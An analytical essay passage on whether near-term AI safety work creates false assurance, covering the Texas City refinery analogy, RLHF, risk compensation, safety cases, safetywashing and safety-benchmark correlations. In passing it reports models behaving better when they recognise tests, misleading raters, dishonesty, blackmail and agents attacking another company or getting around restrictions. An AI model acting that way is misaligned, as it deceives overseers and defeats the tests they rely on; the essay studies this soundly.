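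The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had fallen. It took the lower rates as a sign that its refineries were also safe from major accidents. The panel said this had created "a false sense of confidence".

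BP had plenty of evidence to the contrary. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, leaks and other losses of containment at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In a survey in late 2004, workers said they were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe and complained that managers worried too much about seat belts. The refinery's business plan, dated March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

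BP's senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City, but one of its vice-presidents said they held back because injury rates had improved. The bonus formula also put less weight on process safety after 2003, when managers dropped one measure of it, the share of safety tasks that staff finished on time. That share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

AI companies also know much more about common failures than about catastrophic ones. They can count cases of flattery or bad medical advice across millions of conversations, but no misaligned system has caused a catastrophe, so they have no rate of catastrophes to track. If common failures become rarer every year, a company may start to believe its systems are safe in general.

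More testing helps only up to a point, even if the tests are sound and the model behaves the same way in real use. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 passed tests, that upper limit is about 0.03%. A company that then ran the model on 10 million tasks a year could still see about 3,000 failures a year.

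The comparison with BP is weaker in other respects. Small lies and dangerous deception can share a cause, so a drop in small lies is better evidence about dangerous deception than a drop in sprained ankles is about explosions. The leading AI companies also test directly for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour. Unlike a pipe, however, a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

AI companies are therefore more likely to go wrong by trusting a test that is about the right subject but measures something else. Many safety benchmarks describe a situation to a language model in a few lines and ask what it would do. One casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe.

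Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that an agent at work never gets the neat summary of its situation that a questionnaire gives. In their example, an agent has to learn that the company is about to replace it by finding one email among others about lunch and a fire-safety policy. The agent can then act, while a model answering a questionnaire can only pick an option. They call their evidence preliminary, and nobody yet knows how well questionnaire answers predict what agents do.

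A developer can also report good scores along with reasons to doubt them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, but also found "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

After the Texas City refinery explosion, refineries and chemical plants paid more attention to process safety and began tracking indicators of safety performance, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. AI companies could similarly count the times an agent got around a restriction and report that number separately from users' complaints.

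### Training away the symptom

RLHF rewards answers that look good to people, so it can remove visibly bad behaviour while leaving bad behaviour that looks fine. Critics say this hides problems, and that researchers who no longer see a fault have less reason to look for a deeper solution.

Christiano replies that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results. He thinks RLHF even makes the important problem easier to study, because it produces realistic cases of models misleading their raters. He also doubts that superficial problems force developers to find deep fixes. Without RLHF, he argues, they would have patched the same faults in cruder ways or turned to RLHF later.

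Microsoft's handling of its hostile Bing chatbot supports his view. The company first responded by limiting conversations to five questions. This hid the problem at least as well as RLHF would have, without showing what caused it.

Visible faults can still delay a model's release, though. If OpenAI had had an easy way to stop GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty from showing up in tests, it would have had less reason to hold the model back, whether or not the cause remained.

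Christiano's reply also applies better to researchers than to everyone else. A researcher can compare a model before and after RLHF, but customers and officials usually see only the finished product. If they see no faults, they cannot tell whether the developer removed a fault or taught the model not to show it. Developers can find out by testing the model in situations very different from its training, as Anthropic did with its fixes for blackmail.

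### Safer systems and wider use

A fix can work as intended and still raise the total risk. David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, describes a "ditch of danger" in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As its alignment improves, it becomes useful but imperfect, and nobody knows quite how it works. Its owner then has a strong incentive to deploy it, even though it still doesn't deserve trust.

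Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. The owner is almost certain to get the money but bears only a tiny share of the danger. If owners made 100,000 such decisions, each with an independent risk, the chance of extinction would be nearly 10%.

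The same arithmetic applies to smaller harms. Suppose a fix makes each task ten times less likely to go wrong. Total harm still rises if the company responds by running twenty times as many tasks, or by letting the model do things where a mistake does twenty times as much harm.

Economists have long asked whether people respond to safety in this way. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, studied American rules that required safer cars and found some evidence that drivers had begun to take more risks. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. This tendency to take more risks when protected became known as risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

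Later studies of drivers mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no sign of the effect. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, calls Peltzman's results erroneous. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "primitive" but maintained that critics dispute only the size of the effect.

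Outside ordinary driving, the evidence is mixed:

- Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. It estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.
- Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people either a helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly just to hold an eye tracker. The helmet wearers took more risks in a laboratory task, although a helmet could not protect them in it.
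- Studies of real cyclists disagree. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews several, including one in which helmets made no difference to speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.
- People stood closer to someone wearing a face mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that this was "at best partial" compensation for the protection.

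These studies suggest that people often offset some of a safety gain by taking more risks, but seldom all of it, so rules that made cars safer were usually still worth having.

AI companies may treat risk more like Formula One drivers than like commuters, because they are professionals in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed to develop AI and could choose a faster but unsafe approach. They often did, even in the version where the risk to themselves was highest. This makes risk compensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer, less of a worry. If competitors take risks however dangerous the technology is, making it safer cannot lead them to take many more.

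Peltzman's finding about people outside the car is more troubling. A seat belt protects the driver, but any extra speed also endangers pedestrians. Near-term safety work similarly protects an AI company from failures that would lose it customers or bring lawsuits, and fear of those failures may be one of the main things slowing it down. A misaligned system would mostly endanger people outside the company. The evidence from drivers may therefore understate how much extra risk a company would take, since drivers who speed also risk their own lives.

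*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which weak safety rules backfire if they bind only the firms that adapt a general AI system for particular uses. In the model, safety and performance improve when suitable standards apply to both those firms and the system's creator. The model has not been tested in a real market, but it is a reason to ask who will rely on a safety measure as well as whether it works.

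### What companies did with their results

There is little direct evidence that good safety results have led a company to deploy AI more riskily. The closest case from 2025 or 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described it as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, and as the one people used most autonomously. In the system card, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic judged that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any Anthropic model so far.

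Anthropic explained the apparent contradiction with a comparison, reproduced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An experienced mountain guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because skilled guides take people on harder climbs.

Krueger predicts this pattern, but it doesn't show that the good alignment results caused the wider use. The model was also much more capable, which is reason enough to give it harder work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic limited the model's release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The favourable alignment results evidently did not persuade the company to release it to everyone.

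The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence that safety results can change a decision, but in that case bad results made a company more cautious. Researchers looking for false assurance would need to know whether companies relax their monitoring or give a model more permissions after a good result. The effect on public trust would be easier to measure. Researchers could show a favourable safety report to a randomly chosen half of a group, then ask everyone which tasks they would hand over to the model.

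In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika replied to this worry that many companies had no credible safety efforts. Their reply still applies to some developers. A company that does almost nothing about safety has little to reassure anyone with, so a first safety team is likely to do more good than harm. The reply applies less well to the leading companies, whose long safety reports now give customers and officials something to trust.

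Even those companies can have safety staff without having a credible plan for misaligned systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Leike had co-led. Someone who judged the company by its chatbots would not have noticed the change.

### An argument against making AI safer

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* that safety work could make a catastrophe worse by succeeding for a while. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent her eventual fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

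Their argument about AI has four premises. They consider a reply to each of the first three, and think denying the fourth would be a desperate way to avoid the conclusion.

| Premise | Applied to AI | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | AI will cause a disaster, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths | Optimism: safety can improve faster than the danger grows |
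| Getting worse | The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be | Mitigation: people can limit the damage |
| Comparison | Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure | Holism: the whole course of events matters, not just the first failure |
| Common decency | We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse | – |

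If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. The argument is meant as a puzzle that should make people re-examine their assumptions. It is not an objection to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because neither obviously makes the technology more dangerous over time.

A record of preventing accidents is not enough to justify optimism, since each prevented accident gives AI more time to become powerful. Safety must improve faster than the danger grows, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can. Every safety measure relies somewhere on fallible people or devices. Safety also requires precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without it. More capable AI could help with safety, but the balance between protection and danger would still fluctuate, and a single period when danger outweighed protection might be enough to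 cause a catastrophe.

They think measures to limit the damage face the same obstacles, and may also make the time of failure less predictable. That would raise the average damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the year before. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but if the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average is 125.

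Holists object to the focus on the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town now comes first, but we should obviously save it. The paper replies that nobody can be that sure of what AI will do later. It adds that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding and so bring the final disaster forward. This is close to Krueger's argument about deployment.

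Other holists expect people to learn from the first failure. The paper's reply is that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This assumes that the next climb takes place under the same conditions, which these holists deny.

The weakest premise is that a later failure will be worse. A later fall seems obviously worse for the climber because only her height changes. If an AI disaster comes five years later, the people who have to deal with it will have changed too, and they may be able to contain a system that would have overwhelmed them earlier. The paper concedes something like this. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them on the way down, so providing them might be a great idea.

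The premise that failure is certain is also doubtful, but the argument can hold without it. If a safety measure halved the chance of a disaster but tripled the damage the disaster would do, the expected damage would rise by half.

Much of what near-term safety work leaves behind helps people respond to failures more than it helps prevent them. For example, it leaves investigators who can trace a fault and officials who can stop a release. They will help with a much more powerful system only if they can cope with its failures.

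Most near-term work also prevents harms far smaller than 10,000 deaths. It delays a disaster in the paper's sense only if those harms would have slowed AI down, as small harms sometimes do. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it led to investigations, a lawsuit and a pause in training. If a safeguard had prevented the attack without anyone noticing, Hugging Face would have been spared, but everyone else would have missed the warning. Incident reporting has the opposite effect because it makes small failures harder to ignore.

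### Safety cases

Developers can guard against false assurance by writing down exactly why they believe a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI made them a research subject in 2024.

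In a safety case, the developer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and explains why the evidence for each is sufficient. Suppose a company claims that an agent will not sabotage its research, because the agent never did so in 1,000 tests. A good safety case must state the assumption that the agent behaves the same way when it does not think it is being tested. The company must then find evidence for that assumption or admit a gap that a test score alone would have hidden.

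A safety case also specifies the setting in which the system will be used. If the company made its case for an agent without internet access, it needs a new case before connecting the agent to the internet. This helps keep the company from giving a system more power just because it has behaved well so far.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected the method behind it. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the first design until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment, and rest on the developer not having found anything wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

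Feakins and colleagues also find mistakes in individual proposals. One template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. Another paper implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, whereas Feakins and colleagues think these arguments matter more as systems become more capable.

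Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its authors already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made the related criticism that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

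Their advice is harder to follow in AI than in aviation. Aircraft engineers know from physics and long experience which design choices make a wing stronger. AI developers know much less about which training choices make a model honest, so they have to rely heavily on testing the finished model. But a safety case that covered development would at least record facts that final tests can't reveal, such as whether the company had trained the model on near copies of the test questions.

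## Does near-term work take credit meant for the risks of advanced AI?

In a careful safety case, a developer has to state what its evidence supports. Researchers and companies usually describe their safety work much more loosely, so funders, officials and newcomers can easily credit that work with reducing dangers it doesn't affect. Sceptics think this often happens with near-term work, leaving misalignment research short of money, staff and attention.

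### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The oil company Chevron owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California, and reportedly spends little on it but many millions of dollars advertising it. Environmentalists call this greenwashing. In 2022, people worried about advanced AI adapted the word to "safety-washing", though at least one person who worked in AI ethics remembers hearing that term often in 2018. One of the 2022 examples was a start-up that planned to train AI to operate other software through its programming interfaces. The company presented this as the safest path to general intelligence, apparently because the AI would learn people's preferences from their feedback, but it would also have made AI much more capable.

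An AI company could stop its chatbot from insulting people, call this AI safety, and face fewer questions about misalignment. This would resemble greenwashing, which often does some good. Hotels that ask guests to reuse towels probably save a little water, but guests may come to think that reusing towels is an important part of protecting the climate. A hotel that can look green cheaply also has less reason to do anything expensive.

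Researchers have no agreed measure of progress against misalignment, so safetywashing is hard to prove. Without one, people can also accuse any approach they dislike of safetywashing.

Some safetywashing is deliberate, as when a company sets up a safety team for publicity and gives it no power. But a researcher who sincerely believes that making chatbots polite is a step towards controlling superhuman AI may be overestimating the work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds. Companies under public pressure report safety scores that rise with general ability, and researchers describe ordinary AI research as safety to win grants. People also tend to assume, without any dishonesty, that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher publishes must be safety research. Better measurement should help most with sincere mistakes, because the people who make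 them presumably want to know whether they are wrong.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then rescaled the scores on each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the analysis.

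They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination is called the first principal component, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled test scores, each multiplied by that test's weight. With only two tests, each weighted 0.7, a model that scored 1 on mathematics and 2 on medicine would get 2.1. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for the best one listed.

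Finally, they compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no models tie. If five models are in the same order on both lists, the correlation is 1, or 100%. If the top two swap places on one list, it is 90%, and if one list is reversed, it is −100%. Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and they treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

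| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
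| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked capability. Tests that sound alike could give very different results. More capable models know more, so they did better on ETHICS, which checks whether a model knows what is right. They did no better on MACHIAVELLI, which checks how a model behaves. Results also differed between two common measures of calibration, which is whether a model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because its formula also rewards accuracy. The other measure,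 which leaves that part out, had a correlation of 20.1%.

These results do not fit the complaint that near-term work is mainly to blame. Flattery and resistance to jailbreaks both got worse as models became more capable, though the trend was less clear for jailbreaks. The three main bias benchmarks all had low correlations with capability. QuALITY and GPQA, which both had high correlations, are popular in research on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people cannot judge. Researchers were therefore studying a problem of advanced AI with what were in effect capability tests. A company could more easily have passed off a bigger model as progress on oversight than as progress against flattery.

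### What a high correlation proves

A high correlation means that ranking models by safety score gives much the same order as ranking them by ability. A company can then train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score. This can happen with BBQ, a test of social bias. Part of it uses ambiguous questions to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Another part supplies the missing facts, so a model only has to read carefully. Scores on this easier part, which the test's creators included for comparison, have a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety measure, which could easily have been an honest mistake.

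The correlation suggests that the property would have improved anyway as models became more capable, and that safety researchers would therefore do better to work on something else. The property may still be important, since a chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients whatever caused the improvement.

It also doesn't apply to a technique tested on a single model. An engineer who raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its general ability has made it more truthful, even though TruthfulQA scores and general ability usually rise together across models. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could agree to compare methods only on the same model, but doubt that such agreements last once a benchmark becomes popular, because people want to beat the record and the easiest way is to use a better model.

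The correlation also doesn't show that greater capability caused the higher safety scores. A company that can afford to train a large model can probably also afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues checked whether chat training explained their results by looking at base models, which have not had it. Among these models, capability still had a correlation of 64.2% with MT-Bench scores and 69.7% with TruthfulQA scores. Capability therefore seems to explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. The models also differed enormously in size, and other differences might matter more among only the best models, which are closer in capability.

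A low correlation is even weaker evidence, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative results for weapons knowledge are almost inevitable, because WMDP rates models as safer when they get its questions wrong. These numbers all come from chatbots that predate the current generation of agents, and they can change. For example, TruthfulQA scores were less closely tied to scale among earlier, weaker models.

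A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of a risk that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for unforeseen problems. A system that hides its goals is unlikely to reveal them in response to a fixed list of prompts, so a good score on most of these benchmarks is weak evidence of preparation for misaligned AI.

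Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how often a situation comes up and how much harm a failure does. They suggest a correction for the first problem:

Estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those asking for sexual content. In real conversations, requests for sexual content were more than a hundred times as common as those about self-harm. By the paper's formula, about 9 requests in 1,000 would be for sexual content that the model did not refuse, compared with about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm. (The paper reports a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.) The formula still leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could easily do more damage than hundreds of obscene stories. Only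 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm.

### Safety gains and capability gains

Before any of these measurements, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to tell safety research from capability research. They suggested that researchers measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general ability, then favour methods that improve safety relative to general ability. Ideally, a method would improve safety without improving general ability.

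Suppose, with invented numbers, that one method raises a safety score by 10 points and leaves general ability unchanged, while another raises the safety score by 12 points and general ability by 8. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first method, even though it improves the safety score less, because greater ability may also make a model better at causing harm that the score doesn't cover. They call the balance between safety and ability a "ratio", but nobody can calculate a meaningful one, because the two scores are in different units and somebody has to judge how much danger 8 extra points of ability would bring.

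Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term problems, as they did with AI debate. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on plenty of neglected problems in the meantime. The rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway, and safety researchers can then study the resulting models. This is good advice for a university group, but a company that wants to sell a safer product has little reason to avoid making it more capable as well.

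Commercial incentives create a more serious difficulty for the proposal. Adversarial training, which teaches a model with inputs designed to fool it, makes image classifiers harder to trick but less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. It therefore does well on the proposed balance, but Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most real-world image classifiers don't use it because of these drawbacks. Companies adopted RLHF, by contrast, because it made chatbots more useful, and that usefulness may also have sped up AI progress. The methods that most clearly deserve credit as safety research may therefore be the ones companies are least willing to use, unless researchers reduce their drawbacks or governments require them.

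### X-Risk Sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika's other remedy is the X-Risk Sheet, a 15-item questionnaire that researchers fill in and publish with a paper. Researchers explain how the work would reduce existential risk, which hazards it affects directly and which contributing factors it affects indirectly. They must describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be highly beneficial. They must also name a way it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. Tick boxes cover common weaknesses, such as a method that relies on people being reliable or that competitive companies would be tempted to drop.

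The completed examples are fairly candid. One, for a set of 25 text-based adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, acknowledges that the games offer few opportunities to seek power, which is what many people fear most from advanced AI. It defends the work as a necessary first step because the agents tested could not avoid even blatantly immoral acts.

One critic compared the sheets to the ethics questionnaires that psychology students fill in before an experiment. Most students did what they had wanted to do anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. After about two years of work on AI forecasting, the critic had concluded that it hardly mattered for alignment, and so was unimpressed by one sheet's claim that a forecasting paper could help political leaders cope with AI. At that level of generality, one could claim that almost any AI paper reduces existential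 risk. Forms like this might even increase safetywashing by making researchers talk about safety when they have nothing to say about it.

A researcher who worked for Hendrycks replied that people would exploit blog posts, social influence and vague claims far more than a specific questionnaire. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work helped with safety, and adjusted the story for each audience. The sheet committed them to one public explanation, which the critic could then attack. The researcher wanted sheets only from people who claimed to work on AI safety or asked for money meant for it, so nobody else would have to invent a connection to safety.

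The reply is right about what makes the sheets useful, but it depends on someone reading them. If a funder only checks that each applicant has attached one, the critic's prediction will probably come true. Near-term researchers could fill in a sheet honestly without claiming much. For the Florida form on companion chatbots, they would answer "none" for direct effects on existential risk and "incident reporting" for contributing factors. A reader could then ask who would use the reports and whether those reports would reveal anything about a system that hides its conduct.

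### Is money or attention being diverted?

Misleading credit does the most damage if it moves resources. In 2018 Krakovna described the funding for immediate and longer-term problems as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The loss of researchers from work on one set of problems to the other was negligible. The Future of Life Institute's first grants, which came out of concern about advanced AI, had also paid for some work on AI's economic and legal effects.

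Both funding and the number of funders have since grown. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists major donors to AI safety, who gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, when one donor passes it to another, and many of the figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. Its expected $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, so some may go to risks other than AI.

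Most of the growth comes from donors who already cared about advanced AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a LessWrong post by the compiler of the figures, notes that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation. This fits Krakovna's argument that the two causes draw on different donors.

Near-term work can divert money from misalignment research even while funding for both grows. In a hypothetical example, donors increase their total giving from $100 million to $300 million, the share for near-term work rises from 10% to 40%, and the rest goes to misalignment research. Funding for misalignment research rises from $90 million to $180 million, but it would have reached $270 million if the shares had stayed the same. Manifund lists funding by donor rather than by the problem it is meant to address, so its figures cannot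 show whether this kind of diversion has happened.

Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026, after nothing in 2025. The Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. By November 1 it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. If much of the money went to protecting teenagers from chatbots, the Foundation would not be diverting it from misalignment research, which it had never funded. But other donors might see the total, decide that AI safety has plenty of money and give to something else.

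Donors can protect themselves by saying exactly what they want to pay for. Coefficient is calling for people to found new AI safety organisations and could give the largest $200 million or more. It automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. But larger sums make it more tempting for applicants to describe other work as if it addressed those risks.

Labels can also mislead in older data. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, shows that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, spent $43.2 million on technical safety in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant for the general support of OpenAI. Counting the whole sum as safety research would include money for a company that went on to build some of the world's most capable models. The dataset also shows only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, far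 less than the number of papers would suggest. This probably reflects gaps in the data more than neglect, because AI companies pay for much interpretability research themselves and do not record it as grants.

Near-term work and work on advanced AI more plausibly compete for public money. In the dataset, governments overtook philanthropists as a source of funding around 2023. A government institute has a fixed budget and a remit that ministers can change. When Britain shifted its institute's focus away from bias in 2025, the people who lost out were those who study present harms.

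Near-term work can displace other research more directly inside AI companies, where staff and computing power are limited. For example, two leading interpretability teams have turned towards near-term work. Their leaders think this is also the best preparation for more capable models. If they are wrong, the shift will have diverted some of the field's most experienced researchers from better ways to prepare.

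Krakovna thought media coverage of superintelligence was so poor that it would be better if it stopped altogether, but it continued. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, complains that over the past decade congressional hearings, newspaper articles and technology entrepreneurs have increasingly treated AI safety as a matter of preventing human extinction. If anything, attention seems to have moved towards advanced AI.

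### Research that companies would do anyway

Even if nobody has diverted money, donors can waste it on research that companies would have paid for. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI without large-scale accidents or misuse. Because companies keep some research secret, Delaney and colleagues also asked how such safety research would improve each company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful.

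| Research area | Share of papers | Main incentives for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback, including RLHF | 39% | Makes products much more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability | 24% | Attracts technical staff, and may help improve models |
| Robustness | 13% | Lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Reassure customers and satisfy regulators |
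| Safety by design, such as AI with formal proofs of safety | 3% | Few, since any benefit is distant |
| Model organisms, which are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous | 1% | Few, and the results could invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0% | Mixed, because it can be unclear whose system is to blame |

Companies published the most safety research in areas where it also improved their products. A donor who pays for a slightly better version of RLHF is probably paying for work a company would soon have done itself. Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that the last three areas in the table would progress slowly without outside support, though their search missed some relevant DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems.

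Incentives can also change quickly when a problem that seemed remote becomes expensive. The study found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Two years later, OpenAI was letting outside researchers try to defeat its internal monitoring, after its agents had attacked another company.

Research that companies would do anyway may still be worth doing elsewhere if the companies have reasons to do it badly. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company that designs its own safety evaluations may be tempted to make them easy to pass. Outside evaluators who depend on the company for work may be tempted to do the same. So it can be useful for governments and charities to pay for independent evaluations, even though companies already spend a lot on safety evaluations.

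Near-term work is not always in a company's interest either. Customers will pay for a chatbot that follows instructions, but many also enjoy flattery, and a company may lose users if it removes too much of it. Whether a company would profit from solving a problem is a more useful guide to which projects need outside money than whether the problem exists today.

### What counts as AI safety?

People who work on present harms also complain about credit. Kasirzadeh argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers already fixing today's unreliable systems. This focus may also convince the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and make practical lawmakers suspicious of anything that sounds like science fiction.

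*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. About two-thirds proposed or tested a practical way to reduce a risk, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are faulty or unusual data that can cause a model to make mistakes. On this evidence, present problems are already part of the field, and researchers who work on them can reasonably call their work "AI safety".

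The review's method makes practical work look more dominant than it probably is. The review searched for papers on AI that contained variants of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a common word in ordinary engineering research. It required each paper to express a clear need for safe AI, which removed some of the irrelevant results. But it left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, and online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people who worry about misalignment publish much of their work. The search also ended in November 2023. The review shows that practical safety research is a large field, but it doesn't reliably measure the amount of research on misalignment.

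Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, think both sides have stretched the word "safe". In traditional safety engineering, a safe system is one without an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. AI researchers have extended this to social injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli are right that discrimination was never a central concern of safety engineers. Their case is weaker for existential risk, because a disaster that killed everyone would harm human health. Engineers would, however, find the speculative cause unfamiliar, along with the idea of humanity losing control without necessarily dying out.

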